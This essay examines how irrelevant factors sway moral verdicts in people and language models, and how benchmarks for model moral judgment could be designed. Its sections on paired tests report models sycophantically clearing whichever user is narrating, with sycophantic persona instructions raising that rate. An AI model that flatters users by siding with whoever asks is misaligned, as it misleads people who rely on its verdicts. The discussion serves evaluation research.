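According to van Nuenen and Sachdeva, the models in Cheng and colleagues' study cleared both sides in nearly half of the cases. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026) later tested four personas, each produced by giving a model different instructions, on 1,591 pairs. The baseline persona cleared both sides in 24.6% of pairs, an "objective" one in 19.4%, and two that were more sycophantic, "soft" and "hard", in 40.7% and 62.7%. These differences show how strongly a developer's instructions can influence the result. The lower baseline rate doesn't show that models have improved since Cheng and colleagues' study, because rates vary a great deal between models and ways of using them.

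A rate of 25% is also hard to interpret alone. A judge who tosses a coin for every post will clear both sides in 25% of pairs without favoring anyone, but she will also blame both sides in 25%. If a model clears both sides in 25 pairs out of 100 and blames both in 2, it favors whoever asks. If it blames both in 25, its verdicts may be mostly noise. Researchers therefore need to report both rates. Coin tosses can't explain the higher rates, because a judge who clears both sides in 63% of pairs can blame both in at most 37%.

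When a model can answer only that the user was or was not at fault, another innocent explanation for clearing both sides is that it might have judged that nobody did anything wrong. That should be uncommon here, because the pairs come from posts where the forum sided with the original author, usually against the other party. But reasonable people sometimes disagree with the forum.

Even if a model does favour the narrator, it may not be flattering the user. People who tell their own story explain their own reasons and feelings but describe the other person's behaviour from the outside, so a gullible judge would tend to side with whoever is narrating, even without wanting to please them. Researchers could separate the two explanations by giving a model the same first-person account and saying either that the user wrote it or that the user found it online. If the model is more lenient when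 the user is the author, it is favouring the user, but if it is equally lenient in both cases, it is too trusting of narrators.

This might also explain why the models cleared both sides so often but reacted badly to self-justification. A one-sided story can persuade a judge without looking like an argument, whereas "I did nothing wrong" is openly an argument and gives no new reason to believe it.

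### What may depend on who is asking

Under the same-facts test, two accounts that contain the same relevant facts must get the same verdict on who was at fault. But the accounts people give a chatbot seldom contain the same facts. Maya may leave out that Tom phoned her three times, and Tom may leave out that she had warned him she was ill. A judge who hears only Maya has different evidence from one who hears only Tom, so they can reach different verdicts without either reasoning badly.

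But they should not be very confident. Suppose that exactly one party is at fault in each of 100 quarrels, and that the narrator is that party in 50 of them. If 60% of guilty narrators leave out what they did wrong, the judge will hear 80 blameless stories, 50 from innocent narrators and 30 from guilty ones. The chance that a narrator with a blameless story is innocent is therefore 50/80, or 62.5%.

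A judge could therefore tell Maya "From what you say, it probably wasn't your fault" and later tell Tom the same, and what she had heard would justify both statements. She could not flatly tell each of them that the other was to blame, because she would certainly be wrong about one of them. The paired test counts both replies as clearing the user, so it suits one-word verdicts better than careful ones. The best reply may be to say what the other person might add to the story and how that would affect the verdict.

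A chatbot can properly adjust its tone and advice to the person asking while keeping the same verdict. If Maya simply forgot, it can tell her kindly that she let Tom down and should apologise. It can tell Tom that he has reason to be annoyed and might ask her what happened before he says anything harsh.

Some measures of sycophancy blur this distinction. Besides verdicts, Cheng and colleagues scored whether replies to requests for advice comforted the user, hedged, or accepted the user's description of the problem. Models offered emotional validation in 76% of replies, and people in 22%. But the human rate isn't necessarily the right one, since strangers giving advice may be colder than they should be. *FIGS* (2026) objects that such scores count warmth as sycophancy. Its researchers wrote cold replies to get the lowest possible scores. These replies passed Cheng and colleagues' measures,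 but most failed a separate check on whether they acknowledged the user's feelings appropriately. *FIGS* regards the paired test as a more direct measure of whether a model's endorsement depends on who is asking.

### Naming the criteria

Instructions can also specify what a model should consider. *Can LLMs Imagine Moral Alternatives Beyond Binary Dilemmas?* (Choi, Yang and colleagues, 2026) used 307 original or adapted dilemmas, some based on film plots and others about decisions an AI system might face. Each had two opposed options, to which the researchers added a compromise that kept something important from both sides and a "reframed" option that approached the problem in a new way. The standard instructions asked models to choose the most appropriate option, considering whether it was ethical, feasible and helpful in resolving the conflict.

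They then tried four other sets of instructions on 12 models, shuffling the order of the options. The table shows how often models chose either of the two added options.

| Criteria named | Average of 12 models | GPT-5 | Claude Opus 4.5 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49% | 62% | 53% | 46% |
| Ethics | 52% | 69% | 60% | 41% |
| Ethics and feasibility | 57% | 68% | 67% | 48% |
| Conflict resolution | 60% | 68% | 69% | 59% |
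| All three (standard) | 58% | 66% | 66% | 56% |

Every model chose the added options more often under the standard instructions than when the instructions named no criteria. Naming conflict resolution raised the rate further for 11 of the 12 models. These totals probably understate how many choices changed, because changes in opposite directions cancel out.

Most of this looks like following instructions. A compromise usually resolves a conflict better than a victory for one side, so a model asked to resolve the conflict *should* choose compromise more often. A person could give different answers to "Which option is most ethical?" and "Which option would settle this?" without contradicting herself.

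The first two rows are more troubling. Someone who asks for the most appropriate answer to a moral dilemma, without naming any criteria, presumably wants to know what is right. Yet naming ethics made GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 choose the added options more often and GPT-4o choose them less often. Either the models interpret "appropriate" differently, or a mention of ethics changes their judgment of what is ethical. The second would be instability, because mentioning ethics adds no information about the dilemma.

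In the same study, models may also have responded to who wrote an option. People wrote the added options for 164 dilemmas, and GPT-5 wrote them for the other 143. Human participants chose the added options about equally often in the two sets (60% and 62%). On average, 15 models chose them 41% of the time when people had written them and 82% when GPT-5 had. Choi and colleagues caution that the two sets contained different dilemmas, so GPT-5's options may have suited their dilemmas better. But if models prefer a moral option because it reads like something a model would write, that preference fails the same-facts test. Rewriting the human options in GPT-5's style, without changing what they propose, would show whether models have this preference.

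A similar check could show whether a model that changes its choice when the criteria change is following instructions or judging inconsistently. Researchers could ask the model to rate each option separately for ethics, feasibility and conflict resolution under each set of instructions. If the ratings stay the same and only the final choice changes, the model is weighing the same judgments differently, as instructed. If an option's ethics rating rises because the instructions also mention feasibility, the model has changed its moral judgment of the same case.

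## What the cases share, and how a standard could be drawn

A factor can pass one of the three tests and fail another. In the table, "yes" means that, under that test, the factor may properly change a verdict.

| Factor | Same-facts test | Evidence test | Reflection test | Main error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lives saved or lives lost | No | Only if the speaker's choice of words is informative | No | Too much change |
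| Order of cases | No | Only if the earlier case taught the judge something | Mostly no | Too much change |
| Mood, surroundings, unrelated details | No | No | No | Too much change |
| Intention, knowledge and reasons | Yes | Yes, as far as the judge has reason to believe the fact | Yes | Too little change |
| Record and group membership | Record disputed, race no | Often yes | Record disputed, race no | Too much change |
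| Outcome | Compensation yes, blame disputed | Yes, if the judge doesn't know how the person behaved | Punishment disputed, blame mostly no | Too much change |
| Closeness and vivid suffering | Family disputed, vividness no | Sometimes, for example if a detail shows urgency | Family usually yes, personal force no | Disputed |
| Narrator and form of request | No, if the accounts contain the same facts | Yes, if one side leaves things out | No | Too much change |

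In six of the eight rows, the main error is too much change, partly because of what researchers have chosen to study. They can easily add an irrelevant sentence and see whether the verdict moves. Too little change is harder to detect, because they first have to decide how far the verdict should move. When Schröder and colleagues did change relevant words, such as "wrongfully" to "rightfully", GPT-4o-mini's ratings barely moved.

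### Where each test fails

Applying the same-facts test requires a list of the morally relevant facts. People who disagree about whether the child's death makes Sally more to blame than John can therefore both apply the test correctly and get opposite results.

Whether a factor looks relevant also depends on how we describe it. Kumar and May discuss someone who accepts affirmative action for Black people but not for White people. The factor looks irrelevant if we say she is responding to skin colour, but relevant if we say she is responding to a history of mistreatment. They think we have to describe the factor from the perspective of the person making the judgment, which is hard because people often don't know what influenced them.

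The evidence test is weak in a different way because it measures only how much a cue reveals, not whether the cue is fair to use. Leo's conviction could therefore pass the test, and a court could still keep it from the jury.

The reflection test is only as reliable as the people who reflect. It worked well for the students who read about Tyrone and Chip, since nearly all of them rejected the influence of race. But in a town where almost everyone despises a religious minority, jurors may compare identical thefts by a member of the minority and someone from the majority, and be content to punish the member of the minority more.

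John Rawls gave a partial answer to this in *A Theory of Justice* (1971), where he put special weight on considered judgments, which people make in conditions that favor good judgment. He set aside judgments that people make hesitantly, when upset or frightened, or when they stand to gain from one answer. Only the remaining judgments enter the search for reflective equilibrium, in which we sometimes revise a principle to fit a judgment and sometimes revise the judgment.

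This would exclude some of the jurors' prejudice. A juror who fears the minority, or who wants a convicted man's shop, is not making a considered judgment. But a juror who is calm and confident and has nothing to gain may still despise the minority.

Critics such as Richard Brandt objected that the method is circular. Its users check judgments against principles and principles against judgments, so those who start with prejudices may end up with more consistent prejudices. Rawls's conditions don't obviously solve this problem, because to know that calm people judge better than frightened people, we seem to need some idea of which judgments are right.

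Norman Daniels and other defenders reply that the comparison should also include what we know about people and societies. The jurors' contempt probably depends on false beliefs about the minority that evidence can correct. We also check other faculties by using them. For example, we learn that eyesight is poor in dim light partly by looking again in better light. However, we can also check our eyes with a ruler or by touch, and ethics has no obvious equivalent. If a juror has all his facts right and simply cares less about some people, Daniels's broader comparison may not change his attitude.

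The experiments suggest that Rawls's conditions would rule out judgments made in a state of disgust, although disgust has little effect on people's verdicts, but would not rule out judgments influenced by the order in which people read the cases. Order also influenced philosophers who said they already held stable opinions about the cases. Finding that influence requires comparing people who read the cases in different orders.

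### Whether people agree about what is relevant

If someone has to supply the list of relevant facts, it matters whether people's opinions about relevance are steadier than their verdicts. Some philosophers have predicted that they are. W. D. Ross, an early twentieth-century intuitionist, relied on claims about what counts for or against an act, such as the claim that causing harm counts against it, rather than on intuitions about which particular acts are right. Philip Stratton-Lake, a more recent defender of this view, suggested that framing would not disturb such claims. He found it hard to imagine anyone denying that killing an innocent person counts against the act in Push, whatever their verdict on the case.

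*Are intuitions about moral relevance susceptible to framing effects?* (Andow, 2019) tested this prediction in six experiments with people in Britain. Participants read trolley cases or the disease problem and rated statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 6 (strongly agree). One statement was that the death of an innocent bystander "counts against" pushing him. Another was that preventing five deaths counts in favour of pushing him.

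Changing the agent from Abigail to "you" made no clear difference. In the disease problem, wording affected which program people chose more than what they thought was relevant. The certain program was chosen by 66% of people when they read about lives saved and by 20% when they read about deaths. But of four statements about relevance, wording clearly affected agreement with only one: 74% agreed that 400 people "not being saved" counted against the certain program, and 92% agreed that 400 people "dying" did.

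The order of the cases mattered more. In three experiments, people who had just answered questions about Push were less inclined to agree that saving five lives counts in favour of diverting the trolley in Switch. In the experiment with the most explicit wording, agreement was 93% when Switch came first and 75% when it came second.

Andow describes the framing effects as minor, with a couple of exceptions, and concludes that critics now have to show that intuitions about relevance are unstable. But his averages for this statement imply a d of about 0.4, 0.6 and 0.7 in the three experiments. The last is at least as large as the order effect that Schwitzgebel and Cushman found on verdicts about Switch (0.62).

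A surprising number of people also rejected the statements altogether, from about 6% to 40% depending on the experiment and the statement. Around one in five thought that a death or a rescue counted in one trolley case but not in the other, although both cases involved it.

Perhaps the participants had misunderstood the question. Someone who disagreed that anything "counts in favour" of pushing the man might have meant only that Abigail shouldn't push him. Dabbagh (2021), in *Intuitions about moral relevance*, reran two of the experiments to check. Half of the participants saw the original questions. The others first said what the agent should do, then read a fuller explanation and chose between "agree" and "disagree".

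| Result | Original questions | Clearer questions |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the statements, experiment on "you" or Abigail | 70% | 90% |
| Agreed with the statements, experiment on order | 66% | 87% |
| Treated the same feature differently in two cases, experiment on "you" or Abigail | 23% | 10% |
| Treated the same feature differently in two cases, experiment on order | 26% | 12% |

The order effect disappeared too. With the original questions, 91% of participants who saw Switch first agreed that saving five people counts in favour of diverting the trolley, compared with 62% of those who saw it second. With the clearer questions, the figures were 95% and 93%. Dabbagh also included a simple puzzle (Peter is taller than Alex, and Alex is taller than Max, so who is the smallest?), which only about 90% solved. Some of the remaining disagreement may therefore be due to inattention.

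But the new questions nearly gave away the answer. The statement about the bystander's death now included the words "This is a negative aspect" of the act, and then the claim that this aspect counts against the act when evaluated on its own. Allowing only two answers also hides changes in degree. A participant could agree in both orders that the five lives count, but give them much less weight after reading about Push. People might then change their verdicts while still counting the same facts as relevant, as some of the language models did after reading an unrelated story.

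Both studies also asked about the factors that are easiest to agree on, since hardly anyone doubts that deaths matter. Andow suspects that opinions would be less secure in subtler cases. Surveys can probably identify the obvious factors, but they are less likely to settle whether luck affects blame or how much family ties should count.

### Weak influences and arguable ones

Some philosophers use experiments to argue that large groups of moral beliefs are unjustified. Sinnott-Armstrong's argument from framing effects, described earlier, is one example. To debunk a belief in this sense is to show that people hold it for bad reasons, which leaves open whether it is true. Kumar and May set out the general form of these arguments:

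1. People hold a certain group of beliefs mainly because of some process.
2. That process is a poor guide to right and wrong.
3. So those beliefs are unjustified.

Sweeping arguments of this kind run into the debunker's dilemma, mentioned earlier. Few influences are both clearly irrelevant and strong enough to be the main basis of a large group of beliefs.

Framing and incidental disgust belong on the weak side. People condemn someone who deliberately poisons a co-worker, and Kumar and May know of no experiment in which changing the wording or order reversed that verdict. They also cite Demaree-Cotton's estimate that about 80% of verdicts stay the same when the framing changes. That estimate is less reliable than they suggest, for the reasons given earlier, but their point about the poisoner doesn't depend on it.

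Evolution belongs on the strong side. Natural selection helped to shape moral beliefs, apparently by making people care about fairness, loyalty and harm, which count as relevant in most moral theories. It did so even though it favors survival and reproduction rather than moral truth. Kumar and May compare this to a child whose parents punish her whenever she makes them angry. She will still learn a good deal about right and wrong if they mostly get angry when people lie, steal or hit each other.

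This reply assumes that fairness and harm matter morally, so someone who doubts all our moral beliefs will say it begs the question. Kumar and May answer that their opponents need an assumption too, because nobody can show that evolution led us away from the moral truth without some idea of what that truth might be.

For people, the eight factors fit the dilemma fairly well. Incidental disgust is irrelevant and has almost no effect on average. Positive or negative wording has a modest effect once researchers correct for selective publication. The agent's beliefs and desires have a very large effect, and nearly everyone thinks they should. Outcomes and family ties also have substantial effects, but philosophers disagree about whether they should.

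Two factors, order and personal force, fit less well. People judge Switch noticeably more harshly after Push, though Kumar and May would probably say that Switch is a tricky dilemma about which people are unsure anyway. They agree that muscular force seems irrelevant in itself. But they note that it matters mainly when the harm is active and intended, and that a harm that is active, intended and personal is close to what the law calls battery. They think it is far from obvious that this combination is irrelevant.

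The dilemma does not hold for language models, because some are influenced by factors that are as irrelevant as the smell of a room but have a much stronger effect. These models changed a large share of their answers when experimenters described outcomes as lives lost instead of lives saved, swapped the order of two patients or moved the instructions to another part of the prompt.

Kumar and May's dilemma generalises from research on people, whose moral beliefs have many different causes, so one bad cause is unlikely to dominate them all. But a model's tendency to answer "no" or to choose the first option could affect its answers on every subject at once. The small size of these effects in people is therefore the wrong evidence for reassuring the public about models.

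### Debunking one pair of verdicts at a time

Kumar and May recommend using experiments to challenge pairs of verdicts instead of large groups of beliefs. If a person judges two similar cases differently mainly because of a morally irrelevant difference, she is not justified in holding both verdicts. Experiments suit this kind of argument because psychologists typically change one feature of a case and observe the effect. They can often discover why two verdicts differ, though they seldom discover everything that causes a belief.

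Like the same-facts test, the argument shows only that one of the two verdicts should be given up. Danziger and colleagues (2011) found that judges granted parole to about 65% of prisoners just after a meal and almost none just before the next one. As Kumar and May point out, the well-fed judges could be too lenient just as easily as the hungry ones could be too harsh, which is what newspapers tend to report. Kumar and May also warn against relying on a single study. Critics of this one replied that the hearings were not in random order, and that prisoners without lawyers tended to come up just before a break.

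Someone who has to give up one of two verdicts should give up the one she has less reason to hold. Kumar and May imagine Frank, who condemns dog fighting but not factory farming and learns that he judges them differently only because dogs are familiar to him. If he has more reason to think dog fighting wrong than to think factory farming permissible, he should change his mind about factory farming.

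Kumar and May's method depends on correctly identifying what causes a judgment. They apply it to Singer's argument about the drowning child, citing experiments by Jay Musen which suggest that physical distance explains why people feel less obliged to help children abroad. But Nagel and Waldmann found no effect of distance alone. If they are right, people treat the drowning child and distant famine victims differently for some other reason, which might be a good one.

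The method can also undermine a principle. Philosophers often support the doctrine of double effect on the grounds that it explains why pushing the man seems wrong and diverting the trolley doesn't. If those reactions differ because of something irrelevant, they no longer support the doctrine. It could still be true, but its defenders would need another argument for it.

### How much irrelevant influence is tolerable

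No judge is free of irrelevant influences, so any workable standard has to tolerate some. One option is a fixed limit, like the 45% chance of error that Sinnott-Armstrong suggested. A single number is easy to apply, but it doesn't account for the consequences of a wrong judgment.

The alternative is to let the limit depend on the stakes. Suppose a careful second look costs *k* and would catch any mistake, while a wrong verdict costs *c*. If the chance of a mistake is *e*, the second look saves *e* × *c* on average. It is worth the trouble whenever

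*e* > *k* / *c*.

If Tom needs two minutes to reconsider whether Maya treated him badly, and a wrong verdict would lead to an hour of quarrelling, he should reconsider if the chance of a mistake is above 2/60, or about 3%. If a parole board needs two hours to review a case, and a mistake would keep a prisoner in prison for an extra year (8,760 hours), the threshold for a review falls to about 0.02%. Hours are a crude measure, because the board's time and the prisoner's time belong to different people and an hour in prison is worse than an hour in a meeting, but accounting for either difference would lower the threshold further.

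By this reasoning, an error rate that would be fine for settling a quarrel could be intolerable in a court. For the same reason, Kumar and May can call the average effect of disgust trivial without implying that small effects never matter. They note that any reduction in infant mortality is important, however slight. But they were asking whether disgust is the main basis of people's moral beliefs, and a few points on a 100-point scale are not enough to show that. If a judge were deciding whether to send someone to prison, a few points could change the outcome of a borderline case.

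The distribution of errors matters as well as the rate. Suppose a company uses a model to judge complaints against 10,000 employees, one complaint each, and 200 of the verdicts are wrong. If the errors are random, every employee has a 2% risk of a wrong verdict. If they all result from a bias against one ethnic group with 1,000 of those employees, each member of that group has a 20% risk and everyone else has none. The overall error rate is 2% in both situations, but few people would find them equally acceptable.

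A bias is also harder than random error to correct by asking again. The company can reduce random errors by asking the model five times and taking the majority verdict. But a model that favors whichever option comes first will probably make the same mistake all five times, so the company has to reverse the order of the options instead.

### Why a steady model can still be a bad judge

A developer who wants to reduce irrelevant influences could train a model to give the same verdict no matter which details of a case change. The model would do very well on tests that, like MORPH-1K, are limited to adding irrelevant details. But it would also keep blaming Maya after learning that she had been in hospital.

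In a 2026 paper in *Nature*, Haas, May and colleagues, some of them at Google DeepMind, set out a plan for better tests. Joshua May also co-wrote the debunking paper. The team distinguishes moral performance from moral competence, as UAB Reporter (2026), a publication of May's university, explains. A model performs well if it gives morally appropriate answers, and it is competent if it gives them because of morally relevant considerations.

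Ordinary test questions can't separate the two, partly because models were probably trained on the questions and published discussions of them. Haas and colleagues therefore recommend adversarial questions, which are new to the model and make it hard to guess which answer the questioner wants. They also recommend asking each question in several formats, because models have sometimes given opposite answers to the same question in multiple-choice and open-ended form.

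Their other main proposal is to build each question from parts that researchers can swap, some relevant and some not. Lying to your spouse is usually wrong but may be fine if you are planning a surprise party, so a model should change its judgment when that detail is added, but not when the lie moves from Monday to Tuesday.

Researchers need to test both relevant and irrelevant changes. To see why, suppose they give three models 100 pairs of cases that differ in a fact that should change the verdict, and 100 pairs that differ only in an irrelevant detail. They also include a coin toss for comparison.

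| Judge | Verdict changes in relevant pairs | Verdict changes in irrelevant pairs | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed model | 0% | 0% | 0 points |
| Moderate model | 70% | 8% | 62 points |
| Jumpy model | 95% | 50% | 45 points |
| Coin toss | 50% | 50% | 0 points |

The fixed model gets a perfect score if we test only for invariance, and the jumpy model scores best if we test only for responsiveness. The difference between how often a judge's verdict shifts after relevant changes and how often it shifts after irrelevant ones shows how well the judge tells the two apart. The fixed model does no better than chance on this measure.

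The moderate model has the largest difference, but it isn't the best choice for every purpose. Suppose that missing a relevant fact is twice as bad as reacting to an irrelevant one. The moderate model misses 30 relevant changes and reacts to 8 irrelevant ones, so its weighted error total is 2 × 30 + 8 = 68. The jumpy model misses 5 and reacts to 50, for a total of 2 × 5 + 50 = 60, which is slightly better.

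In real use, though, irrelevant differences are probably far more common than relevant ones, because people describe the same quarrel in different words. With 900 irrelevant pairs for every 100 relevant ones, the moderate model's total error rises to 60 + 72 = 132 and the jumpy model's to 10 + 450 = 460. A test with equal numbers of each kind can therefore favor the model that does worse in real use.

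Before anyone relies on these rates, researchers need to compare them with the noise floor, which may account for most of the moderate model's 8%. They also need to check the direction of each change, because a shift toward blaming Maya *more* once the case includes the hospital shouldn't count in the model's favor. And they need to collect ratings as well as yes-or-no verdicts, since many relevant facts should make an act seem somewhat better or worse without reversing the judgment.

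Even then, a model could score well by reacting to particular words. It might have learned, for example, that "hospital" usually means an excuse. To catch this, researchers could write a version in which Maya was in hospital a year before the flight, or went in the day after it. A model that excuses her there has responded to the word rather than the reason. As holism about reasons would predict, researchers can't use one list of relevant words for every story. They have to decide case by case what each change does.

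### Who decides what counts as relevant

Many tests leave that decision to the public and score a model by how often it agrees with people. *Beyond Verdicts*, by Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, criticises existing evaluations for focusing mainly on whether models match human judgments. Agreement can hide serious faults, as it did on the original items in Schröder and colleagues' study. People also have biases, and a model that copied them exactly would get full marks on these tests.

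If models reason better than most people, agreement with humans is an even stranger target for them. Cosmos Institute's *Are Frontier Models Good at Ethics?* describes current systems as "probably more adept at moral reasoning than the median human". Its support for this is mostly an invitation to put moral questions to a good model and judge the answers, which is weak evidence because an answer can sound wise without being right. In UAB Reporter, May makes a similar objection to studies in which people preferred a model's ethical reasoning to a newspaper ethics columnist's. He does not think current systems have moral competence, though he thinks future ones might.

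Human agreement is more useful for deciding which changes to a case should matter than for scoring verdicts. Researchers could show people both versions of a case and ask whether the difference should affect the judgment. If nearly everyone says it should, the pair belongs in the responsiveness test. If nearly everyone says it shouldn't, the pair belongs in the invariance test. Researchers should not require unanimity. When only 90% of participants can work out that Max is shorter than Peter, researchers can't expect much more than 90% agreement on a moral question.

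A panel of experts could do the same job more carefully. Philosophers' quick verdicts depend on the order in which cases are presented as much as other people's do, but panel members could take longer, see every version of a case, write down their reasons and challenge one another. They might still share a blind spot, especially if they all trained at the same few universities.

Experts could also assess a model's reasoning instead of its verdicts. *MoReBench* (Handoko, Siegel and Lee, 2026) presents a benchmark of how models reason about moral questions and contrasts it with tests that focus on outcomes. Assessing reasoning lets experts credit a thoughtful answer to a question on which people disagree. On its own, it would miss a model that writes sensible reasons and then ignores them, so it works best alongside tests of whether the verdict changes when it should.

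For some factors, the right standard depends on the role of whoever is judging. Leo's conviction, for example, is treated differently at trial and at sentencing. Hospitals and courts have already worked out many of these standards, often after long public argument, and a model that assists them can be held to the same ones. A general chatbot has no fixed role. It may act as a friend, a referee and a legal adviser in one afternoon, and in practice the company that develops it decides which facts it should ignore. Users can't easily find out what the company decided, let alone appeal against it.

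Careful people disagree about the remaining factors, such as whether outcomes affect blame. It would be arbitrary to mark a model wrong for giving Singer's answer or Williams's about duties to strangers. A fairer standard would accept a range of answers, provided that a model's answer stays the same when only irrelevant details change. For example, a model could answer that parents may put their own children first, or that they should give much more to strangers, as long as it does not give one answer to a parent who asks "Should I donate?" and the other to a parent in the same position who asks "Should I keep the money?"

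A model could avoid this kind of inconsistency by always replying that people disagree. That is sometimes the most honest answer, but a model that always gave it would be as useless as the fixed model. Researchers would need to include cases with a clear answer and check that the model takes a position on them.

The range also needs limits. Haas and colleagues note that moral norms vary between cultures, and suggest that we may eventually need a global effort to develop tests for particular cultures. In the town that despises a minority, a test built only from local opinion would accept harsher sentences for that minority. To prevent this, the test's designers would have to decide before surveying anyone that some factors, such as a defendant's religion, are outside the acceptable range everywhere. They could defend that decision with arguments about fairness and evidence against the town's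 false beliefs.
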